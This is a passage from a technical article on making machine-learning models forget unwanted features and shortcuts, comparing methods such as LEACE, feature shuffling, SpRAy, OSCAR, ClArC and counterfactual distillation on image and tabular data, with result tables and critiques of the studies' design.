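2. Run the model on the original and the copies, and average the 20 ratios.
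3. Adjust the parameters by a small step that lowers this average.
4. Repeat for the other examples, usually for one pass through the data.

The formula does not reward correct answers. A model that gave the same output for every input would have a sensitivity of zero, so the method depends on taking small steps and stopping early. Dividing by the size of the noise is also essential. When the researchers left out this division, accuracy fell below 10% and the model assigned every image to one class.

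The table compares the original models, models retrained without the feature, and models unlearned with Ferrari.

| Feature and data | Accuracy: original | Retrained | Ferrari | Sensitivity: original | Retrained | Ferrari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth, photographs of faces | 94.9% | 79.5% | 92.3% | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Marital status, income data | 82.5% | 65.3% | 81.0% | 1.31 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
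| Number of pregnancies, diabetes data | 82.1% | 64.2% | 79.5% | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Names, film reviews | 91.4% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Ferrari reduced the sensitivity almost as far as retraining and kept far more of the accuracy. The sensitivity figures are less impressive than they look, because sensitivity is the quantity that Ferrari minimises. The accuracy of the retrained models is also suspiciously low. About three-quarters of the people in the income dataset are below the income threshold, so a program that always answered "below" would beat the retrained model by about ten points. Removing one column shouldn't lower accuracy that much, which suggests that the retraining was faulty and that Ferrari's advantage in accuracy is overstated.

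Better evidence comes from an attack that tried to reconstruct the hidden feature from the model. When that feature was the mouth, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on the original model, 51% after Ferrari and 48% after retraining.

Another experiment resembles the hospital marker. One participant secretly added a 5-by-5-pixel square to the corner of its training images and gave them all a label of its choice. On a standard set of small photographs, the model gave the planted label to 95% of the images with the square. Ferrari reduced that share to 0.3%, while fine-tuning on clean images reduced it only to 88%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 87.6% to 89.9% after Ferrari. So the method can remove a compact, visible shortcut if someone knows where it is. It wouldn't remove a proxy elsewhere in the image, just as *v* + *c* has no sensitivity to the suburb column.

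### Erasing the information inside

A model that doesn't respond to a feature may still store it, as the third of the lender's replacement models does. Guo and colleagues try to keep the information out of the activations. They split the network into a lower part, which turns the image into activations *h*, and an upper part, which uses *h* to choose the label. The goal for the lower part is to minimise

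α · [ −I(h, x) + γ · I(h, s) ]

where *x* is the image, *s* the unwanted attribute, and α and γ are positive constants. The negative term rewards activations that preserve the image and the positive one penalises activations that reveal the attribute. Nobody can compute these amounts exactly for a real network, so a small auxiliary network estimates them. It judges how much of the image survives by trying to redraw it from *h*, and how much of the attribute survives by trying to predict it from *h*. The upper part learns its task separately.

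The researchers tested the forgetting by training an attacker to predict the unwanted attribute from the activations. In one experiment, the task was to recognise a person's gender and the unwanted attribute was race, which the dataset divides into seven groups. The attacker's accuracy fell from 31.1% to 13.5%, about the same as random guessing, while accuracy on the task fell from 83.3% to 79.5%. When the task was to recognise smiles and the unwanted attribute was whether the person was male, the attacker's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 51.4% and task accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.3%. These are good results, though a better attacker might have found more.

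The method works during training, so it can't repair a finished model without retraining it. It also assumes that the attribute carries no information about the correct label, which excludes shortcuts, the case where rankings are most useful. A hospital marker, for example, becomes a shortcut only if it is associated with pneumonia in the training data.

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, can be applied to a finished model. It sets a more modest goal: no linear classifier, meaning one that just takes a weighted sum of the activations, should be able to predict the feature any better than a constant guess. This is possible exactly when no activation is correlated with the feature. For a feature with two values, the average activations of the two groups then have to be the same. LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible average change:

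LEACE(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the activations. *W* rescales them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, *P* picks out the directions related to the feature, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling.

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated activations that vary equally. They average (3, 1) on images from hospital A and (1, 1) on an equal number from hospital B. Only the first activation's average differs between the hospitals, so LEACE sets that activation to its overall average of 2 on every image. For example, it changes an image's activations from (4, 0) to (2, 0) without using that image's hospital label.

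LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If an activation is +1 or −1 equally often at hospital A and always 0 at hospital B, its average is 0 at both hospitals, so LEACE changes nothing. But squaring the activation identifies the hospital every time, and the later layers of a network can easily compute something equivalent.

An information-theoretic approach requires the new representation *ĥ* to be fully independent of *a*, so that *I*(*ĥ*; *a*) = 0. Among the representations that meet this condition, the best is the one that keeps the most useful information. When the representation is a single number, one method is to give the same new value to images at the same position within their group. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 60 and 80 at hospital A and between 20 and 40 at hospital B. Images at 70 in A and 30 in B are both in the middle of their hospital's range, so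 both become 50. Images at 75 and 35 both become 55. The new values preserve the order within each hospital but are independent of which hospital an image came from.

This method requires knowing where each image came from, even when the model is in use. It also removes real differences between the groups as well as artificial ones. For example, the two hospitals in Zech and colleagues' data had pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%. A diagnosis independent of the hospital would have to flag the same share of images at both. If it flagged 34.2%, at least 33 of every 100 patients at the second hospital would get a false alarm. With rates that far apart, completely erasing "taken at hospital A" would make the classifier useless, and an engineer is better off making it insensitive to things that should not affect the diagnosis.

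### Shuffling the feature

Yang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Feature Unlearning*, propose the simplest of these methods. It uses the same operation as permutation importance, but on the training data, and then lets the model learn from the result:

1. Draw a random permutation π of the training records.
2. Give each record *i* the feature value of record π(*i*), and leave its other features and its label alone.
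3. Fine-tune the existing model on the shuffled data with its original loss function.

After shuffling, an applicant with a long commute in the lender's data might have a suburban or a central address, regardless of the risk. The original model, *v* + *s*, makes many errors on such data. Fine-tuning reduces them by lowering the weight of *s* and raising that of *c*. Shuffling avoids the problem with blanked columns because training on the random values lowers the column's weights. The shuffled column also keeps its original distribution, so the data contains unusual combinations of values but no unusual individual values, such as a black block.

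The guarantee begins with independence. Because π ignores the contents of the records, a record's new value comes from some other record and reveals nothing about its own label or other features. The only exceptions are records that happen to get their own value back, and on average there is just one of these however large the dataset is. With a large dataset, therefore, *p*(*a*, *r*, *y*) is almost exactly *p*(*a*) · *p*(*r*, *y*), where *y* is the label. It follows that

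p(y | a, r) = p(a) · p(r, y) / [ p(a) · p(r) ] = p(y | r)

After a feature's column is shuffled, the best prediction from all the columns is the same as the best prediction without that column, which is what a retrained model would learn. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the mutual information between the shuffled feature and everything else falls to zero, and the Shapley values of the remaining features are almost surely the same in the unlearned model as in a retrained one.

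*Feature Unlearning* states that the guarantee holds "under mild assumptions". The independence in the data is fairly secure, but it makes the model insensitive to the feature only if fine-tuning gets close to the best possible model. The *Alice in Wonderland* experiment suggests that fine-tuning can fall short of this. A large network might also memorise the accidental pairings that a single permutation creates, though drawing a new permutation for every pass through the data would make that harder.

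Yang and colleagues tested the method on six tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets, with three kinds of neural network. The comparison methods were those of Warnecke and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues. They used eight measures:

| Measure | What it compares or tests | Result on the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Test retention index | Accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models | Close to 1 |
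| Efficiency index | Time taken, compared with retraining | About 10 times as fast |
| Robustness against shuffling | Whether predictions survive another shuffle of the feature | Close to 1 |
| SHAP retention index | The feature's relative importance after unlearning | Close to 0 |
| SHAP distance to zero | The absolute size of its SHAP value | Close to 0 |
| Membership inference attack | Whether an attacker can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one | Close to 0.5, the same as guessing |
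| Demographic parity | Difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions | Close to 0 |
| Equalised odds | Difference between groups in error rates | Close to 0 |

They also tried images, using a vision transformer trained to classify gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and shuffling noses and eyes among the faces. The test retention index averaged 97.31% after 20 passes through the data and 99.12% after 100. This is encouraging for X-rays, since swapping the corners of the images would put A's token on some of B's patients and B's token on some of A's. But the engineer would need to know where the token is, and swapping corners would also shuffle anything else there.

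For the tables, Yang and colleagues used a ranking to choose what the model should forget, picking the most important feature and the second most important one. They didn't choose these features because anything was wrong with them. The choice makes sense as a hard test, because the top feature has a large influence to remove, whereas nearly any method, even one that does nothing, will appear to remove a column the model barely uses. The same goes for noses and eyes, which are reasonable evidence of gender. The study shows that shuffling can remove a highly ranked feature, but it doesn't address whether anyone should remove one.

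### Checking the result with SHAP

One way to check whether a model has forgotten a feature is to see whether the feature has dropped from the top of an importance ranking to the bottom. Xu and colleagues also rely on attribution, because the tests designed for deleted records don't carry over to features. They compare guided backpropagation maps from before and after unlearning, and they measure the change in accuracy. Neither is strong evidence of forgetting, because guided backpropagation maps may hardly depend on the model, and accuracy stays the same whether a method removes an irrelevant feature or removes nothing.

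The SHAP measures in the shuffling study are more informative, but they inherit SHAP's weaknesses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, ask whether a small average SHAP value necessarily means that a feature is irrelevant. A variation on the two-copies example shows why one should be careful. The data are the same as before, but the model is now

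f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ · (2x₁ − 1)

On the two inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the interventional calculation starts from the average output of ½. If *x*₂ is set first, the average falls to 0, because *x*₁ is still random and the possible outputs are −1 and 1. If *x*₂ is set second, the average rises from ½ to 1. The changes are −½ and +½, so the SHAP value of *x*₂ is zero. It is also zero at (0, 0), so its average over the dataset is zero. Yet changing *x*₂ from 1 to 0 at (1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0.

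Successful shuffling would rule out this model, because the shuffled data include the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the model gets wrong. But a SHAP score near zero can't show that the shuffling worked. The robustness measure is a better test of that, because it changes the feature and records what happens to the predictions.

Proxies are a separate problem. Neither SHAP nor another shuffle of the same column would detect them, but demographic parity might. If Yang and colleagues defined the groups by the feature they had removed, then a difference close to zero means that the model treated the groups alike, with or without proxies. Their datasets may have contained few good substitutes for the top features. The lender's data does contain a good substitute, so after a perfect shuffle and perfect fine-tuning, the new model is *v* + *c*, the suburb column has a SHAP value of zero, and every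 applicant still gets exactly the same score as before.

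## Ranking and removing shortcuts in image classifiers

The lender in the last example could name the suburb column before computing any scores, but an X-ray classifier's inputs are pixels, not named columns. An attribution method gives an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels about 50,000 scores, one per pixel, and it makes little sense to ask a model to forget a single pixel. Someone has to use the scores to identify a candidate that can be named, such as "the tag in the corner", before the engineer can choose a removal method. Removal methods differ in how much information about the shortcut they require.

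### Grouping heatmaps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier that used Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs, and both were good at recognising horses. The researchers used LRP to draw heatmaps, also called saliency maps. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed this among the collection's nearly 10,000 photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction but hardly affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer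 from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

Checking heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

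1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and cluster them.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are.
5. Have a person look at each group and name what its heatmaps have in common.

The "spectral" part is in the clustering. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common version, in which the similarity of heatmaps *h*_i and *h*_j is

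s_ij = exp( −‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ² )

The similarity of two heatmaps is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as they differ more, at a rate set by the constant σ. The next step is to put all the similarities in a matrix *S* and compute *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of *S*. If the heatmaps formed three groups with no similarity between them, *L* would have exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. In real data the groups overlap a little, so the first three eigenvalues would be small and the fourth clearly larger. That jump suggests that the model has three strategies for the class.

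The older classifier had four groups for horses: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles or other riding equipment. The tag formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture. Ranking regions by median rank could have missed a tag whose position varies in this way.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted this border, and changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing the shortcut.

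### Comparing three models

SpRAy works only if a person can recognise what a group of heatmaps has in common. That is difficult for a feature that people can't see, like a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara and colleagues designed their method, OSCAR, for such cases. It computes the median-rank list of regions described earlier for three models: the one being tested, a reference model trained on data balanced for the sensitive attribute, and a model trained to predict the attribute. If the tested model uses a shortcut linked to sex, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's in ways that the reference model's ranking doesn't explain.

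The measure of this is a partial correlation. OSCAR fits a straight line that predicts the tested model's ranks from the reference model's, and keeps the errors of that prediction. It does the same for the sex predictor, then correlates the two sets of errors. Here is an invented example with four regions of a face, where the task is to recognise blond hair:

| Region | Rank in reference model | Rank in tested model | Rank in sex predictor | Share of the partial correlation |
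|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13% |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Chin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 53% |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 | 30% |

The tested model and the sex predictor rank the regions identically, so the partial correlation is 1. The last column is OSCAR's region contribution score, which multiplies a region's two errors after putting them on a common scale. The chin comes first, as it should, because both models rank it higher than predicted from the reference model's ranking. But the background comes second, even though all three models rank it last, because the product of the errors is also positive when both models rank a region lower than predicted. Having only four regions exaggerates this problem, but an engineer should still check that the tested model actually uses a high-scoring region.

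Achara and colleagues trained models on data with very strong shortcuts. For CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. The training set had 4,975 each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 25 each of blond men and non-blond women. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and nearly all the patients with fluid were women. For brain MRI scans, the task was to detect Alzheimer's disease, and nearly all the scans showing it were of men.

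The partial correlations were high, at 0.85 to 0.97 for CelebA, 0.76 to 0.92 for CheXpert and 0.89 for the MRI scans. A better test is whether they fall when the shortcut weakens. The researchers raised the number of exceptions, such as blond men, from 25 to 2,000 in each of the two rare groups. The correlation then fell below zero for CelebA and towards zero for CheXpert. The region scores for CelebA initially highlighted the lower part of the face and later shifted towards the hair. For CheXpert they were spread across the chest, so there was no single region to remove. The MRI result is less certain because the sex predictor was right only 79.3% of the time and there were too few patients for a perfectly balanced reference model.

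The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to predict sex from the hair classifiers' activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.982 on the model with the shortcut and 0.972 on the balanced one. Both models therefore held information about sex, but the balanced model did far better on the groups that the shortcut misleads. Checking only whether the information was present would not have shown which model had the shortcut.

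To show how the region scores could be used, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the shortcut regions when the model was running, without changing its parameters. They first subtracted each region's contribution to the agreement between the tested and reference models, which should mark regions that the task needs. They scaled the result to a score *s* between −1 and 1, and gave each region of the network's last feature maps the weight

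weight = 1 − k · s

where *k* has one value for positive scores and another for negative ones. With *k* = 1, a region with a score of 0.8 keeps 20% of its weight, and one with a score of −0.5 rises to 150%. With *k* = 2, the first region's weight becomes −0.6, so its evidence counts in the opposite direction. The table shows accuracy on whichever of the four groups, such as blond men, the model handled worst. As a control, the researchers moved the scores to the wrong regions.

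| Network and data | Before | After damping | After damping the wrong regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, CheXpert | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, CheXpert | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

Damping worked very well in one case, moderately well in another, and hardly at all on X-rays, where the shortcut was spread out and the fluid varied in position. The researchers reported no damping results for the MRI scans.

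A practical objection is also that the region scores require a reference model trained on balanced data, and an engineer who had that model could simply use it. The researchers needed balanced data to choose the values of *k* as well, using three-quarters of a balanced test set and measuring accuracy on the remaining quarter. OSCAR is more useful for auditing, such as checking whether an imbalance in the training data has done any harm.

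### Penalising attention to marked regions

If the engineer can draw around the shortcut, the most direct remedy is to train the model to ignore the marked pixels. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez introduced this method in 2017 as Right for the Right Reasons (RRR). In simplified form, its loss is

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ_j m_j (∂f/∂x_j)²

where *m*_j is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the squared gradient saliency of the marked pixels, so the attribution score becomes something to minimise. Ghitu and colleagues' training method, described earlier, is a stricter version of this penalty.

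Marking regions by hand takes a lot of work. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, automate it for vision transformers. A language model lists concepts that should matter for a class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in each image. The list can include useful context, such as a branch for a lorikeet, which a simple outline of the bird would exclude. With Φ_p as the relevance of pixel *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1, fine-tuning then minimises

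0.5 · mean over concept pixels of [ −log Φ_p ] + 1.2 · mean over other pixels of [ −log(1 − Φ_p) ]

The first term penalises low relevance on concept pixels, and the second penalises high relevance on any other pixel. Training with only these terms produces heatmaps that closely match the concepts but makes the model much less accurate. Elisha and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards the model for keeping its original predictions. They report that training on 1,500 images improved accuracy on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches and odd viewpoints. This improvement matters more than the better heatmaps, because a heatmap that training has directly optimised is no longer an independent check on the model.

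### Finding a direction for the shortcut

Marking pixels doesn't work for a shortcut such as the overall brightness of an X-ray, because the mask would cover the whole image. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods look for the shortcut in the activations instead. They need a label for each image that says whether it contains the shortcut, but no drawing. From these labels they compute a concept activation vector, a direction in the space of activations that represents the shortcut:

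v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *q* is 1 for images with the shortcut and 0 for the others. The formula gives the average activations of images with the shortcut minus the average for those without it. All the images should come from one class, such as patients with pneumonia, because otherwise the direction would also capture the difference between sick and healthy lungs.

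Many researchers instead train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, tested both approaches by adding a known shortcut to images and recording how the activations moved. The covariance direction was more than 90% similar to the true average movement, while the classifier directions were less than 60% similar. A classifier's weights depend on the noise in the data as well as on the difference between the two groups' centres.

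The ClArC methods use the direction in different ways. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a new layer into the network that sets the shortcut component of every image to the same value:

a_new = a − v vᵀ (a − z)

where *v* now has length 1 and *z* is the average activation of images without the shortcut. If *v* = (1, 0) and *z* = (2, 5), an image with activations (7, 3) becomes (2, 3). This is similar to LEACE, except that LEACE moves images to the overall average and takes correlations between activations into account. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) gives every image the shortcut during fine-tuning, which stops the shortcut from helping to distinguish one class from another.

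Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · (∇_a f · v)²

The term in brackets measures how much the output changes when the activations move slightly along *v*. The method applies the idea of RRR to a concept instead of a patch of pixels. The earlier layers have to stay frozen during fine-tuning because updating them could move the shortcut to a different direction.

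Dreyer and colleagues compared these methods using four shortcuts and three network designs. The table shows the accuracy of one design, VGG-16, on images that contain the shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Skin lesions, message hidden in the pixel values | 34.9% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
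| ImageNet, printed timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour, shirt collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on images with the shortcut for all three designs. RRR almost matched it on collars, which have a definite location, but didn't help with brightness. P-ClArC did well on brightness but damaged the hair classifier. Its accuracy on people without collars also fell, from 93.7% to 56.6%, presumably because the direction for collars overlapped with something the classifier needed.

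RR-ClArC can also make a model unlearn a feature for only one class. Dreyer and colleagues used this to stop a model from treating a timestamp as evidence of a tench, a kind of fish, without making it worse at recognising digital clocks. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on clocks and similar classes because they change the activations for every class at once. Unlearning a feature for only one class would solve the earlier problem of mountains, which are spurious evidence for marmots but good evidence for volcanoes.

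### Teaching with counterexamples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which Sidney Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither marked pixels nor labels for the shortcut. A counterfactual is a version of an image with just enough changed to alter the model's decision. CFKD uses counterfactuals to find out what the model relies on and then to correct it:

1. An image generator makes counterfactuals for each training image.
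2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether each new image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the process can repeat.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate a bold watermark with smiling. To make the classifier label a serious face as smiling, the generator may darken the watermark. The teacher still labels the face as not smiling, so the dataset gains a serious face with a bold watermark, which is the combination it lacked. If the generator changes the mouth instead, the teacher also labels the face as smiling, and the image is discarded because the dataset already has plenty like it.

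This method needs no ranking, and nobody has to suspect the watermark beforehand. It can also work when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, whereas the ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without it. The drawbacks are that the method has to generate images and needs a teacher who can judge them.

### Nine small datasets with strong shortcuts

The original papers on these methods mostly used large datasets or shortcuts chosen by the researchers. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD under harder conditions, alongside two established methods that don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced sample. Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where the loss is highest. A group is a combination of class and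 shortcut, such as serious faces with a bold watermark. Every method except CFKD requires a group label for each image.

They used five sources of images:

- **Squares:** artificial pictures in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small red square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** celebrity photographs with a watermark whose boldness is the shortcut.
- **Blond:** celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour.
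- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, in which a difference in colour between the hospitals is a shortcut for breast cancer metastases.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size is a shortcut for stage of growth.

Follicles had 1,507 images and a naturally occurring shortcut. The other four datasets each came in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric version, it gave the right answer for half the images in one class and 98% in the other. The rarest groups therefore had eight images for training and two for validation, the data used to choose between versions of a model.

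The uncorrected networks were highly accurate on data with the same shortcut. On symmetric Camelyon17, the uncorrected network was 99.0% accurate on the validation images but 55.3% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives each method's test accuracy, averaged over the four groups, when the method had the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
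|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
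| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Mean | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The three explanation-based methods had the highest averages, and CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. It was also the only method that helped much with Blond, where the shortcut is a complicated mixture of features such as hairstyle, make-up and jaw shape. On symmetric Squares, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%.

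Some of this lead comes from the design of the study. DFR works best with images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender gave it images the network had already seen, to keep the comparison equal. For most datasets it had only 32 images, which the network had usually memorised, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, DFR came second. Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but this study used it to repair a finished one.

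CFKD also had an advantage, because the teacher standing in for a human expert was another network trained on balanced data. Bender is also the first author of the original CFKD paper, so the study isn't fully independent of the method it favours. Even so, the researchers report that CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy didn't change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. They inspected the generated tissue images and couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A pathologist might have been able to, but an engineer working alone would have the same difficulty.

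### When the group labels come from SpRAy

Few datasets have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which they regard as the only widely applicable alternative to labelling by hand. They couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine datasets (both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17). The next table shows average group accuracy on the other five, with results from the true labels before the slash and results from SpRAy's labels after it.

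| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% |
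| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% |

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the shortcut is simple and fills the picture, but much worse for Smiling. Of the 30 serious faces SpRAy put in the group with bold watermarks, only six belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy became known for finding a tag in a corner, but that tag was either present or absent. Every photograph in Smiling had a watermark of some strength, and there were very few exceptions to learn from.

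Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the shortcut the researchers wanted to correct. In Camelyon17, it separated out a few images with a black bar across them, and in Blond it grouped photographs by background colour. These groupings were useless for correcting the intended shortcut, but they may have reflected other shortcuts that the model used. The black bar, for example, appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network could have learned to use it.

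The successful cases also took work and prior knowledge that the table doesn't show. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps as points and drew the groups by hand. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and types of plot, and they knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Some heatmaps that looked sensible produced poor groups, while some that looked bad produced good ones.

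### Choosing a model with two images

In the table, RR-ClArC did better on symmetric Squares with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Label quality can't explain this, so the cause is more likely chance in choosing the final model. Delzer and Bender tried many settings for each method and kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. The rarest group had only two of these images, so getting one more of them right raises that average by 12.5 percentage points.

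When a rare group has only two validation images, searching through more models makes this problem worse. A corrected model that is right about only 30% of the group's images has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. A search through 100 such models would produce about nine that appear perfect on the group, and the engineer would have no way to tell them from one that classifies the whole group correctly.

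In several of the study's tests, validation accuracy was a poor guide to the best model or settings. For asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but the sixth layer gave the best results on the test data. For Follicles, computing the shortcut's direction slightly differently would have raised P-ClArC's test accuracy from 76.6% to 81.1%. The problem was worst for RR-ClArC because it has the most settings, including a penalty strength that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. For symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of its 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the best model trained with true labels, but it ranked twelfth on the validation images. For Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was no better than choosing a model at random.

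### Working without group labels

An engineer who has no group labels should first check whether existing records can serve as labels. If the shortcut comes from the hospital, the record of where each image was taken may be enough. Labelling a visible marker by hand is also feasible for a small dataset, such as 1,000 X-rays, because each image takes only a quick decision.

If neither is possible, SpRAy is worth trying for shortcuts that are simple and easy to see. P-ClArC is then a safer choice than RR-ClArC because, with SpRAy's labels, it improved on the uncorrected model for all five datasets, whereas RR-ClArC made the Follicles model worse. Fine-tuning with P-ClArC also took only a minute or two, so an engineer could repeat it with different groupings and check whether the results agree.

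CFKD is the better option for complicated or unsuspected shortcuts if an expert is available. The study generated four counterfactuals for each image, so a human teacher would have had to judge 4,000 counterfactuals for a dataset of 1,000 images. That is more work than labelling a known shortcut, but nobody has to know what the shortcut is.

Another approach is to rank the network's own connections. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) treat the unwanted feature as if it were a class, and score each connection by how strongly it is active for that class, how much the loss depends on it, and how specific it is. They then change only the weight of the top connection. The method doesn't need group labels, and they report that it matches or beats methods that retrain the model. Someone still has to name the feature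 and provide examples of it, so that a copy of the network can learn to recognise it.

Whichever method the engineer chooses, the most valuable labels are probably those on the validation images. If a rare group has only two images, a model's measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 50 images, the typical error in that measurement is at most about seven percentage points. For the hospital marker, the engineer would need X-rays from 50 pneumonia patients without hospital A's token and 50 healthy patients with it. If the hospital has too few of these X-rays, the engineer could make more by swapping tokens between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

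## Choosing which words of a text to unlearn

A private fact is usually a small part of a text, like a hospital marker on an X-ray. In the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words give the author's genre. Words such as "in", "the" and "of" appear in many other sentences that a language model should still be able to write.

The simplest unlearning method for text, gradient ascent, ignores this difference. Ordinary training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, by minimising

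Σ_i log p(y_i | question, y_1 … y_(i−1))

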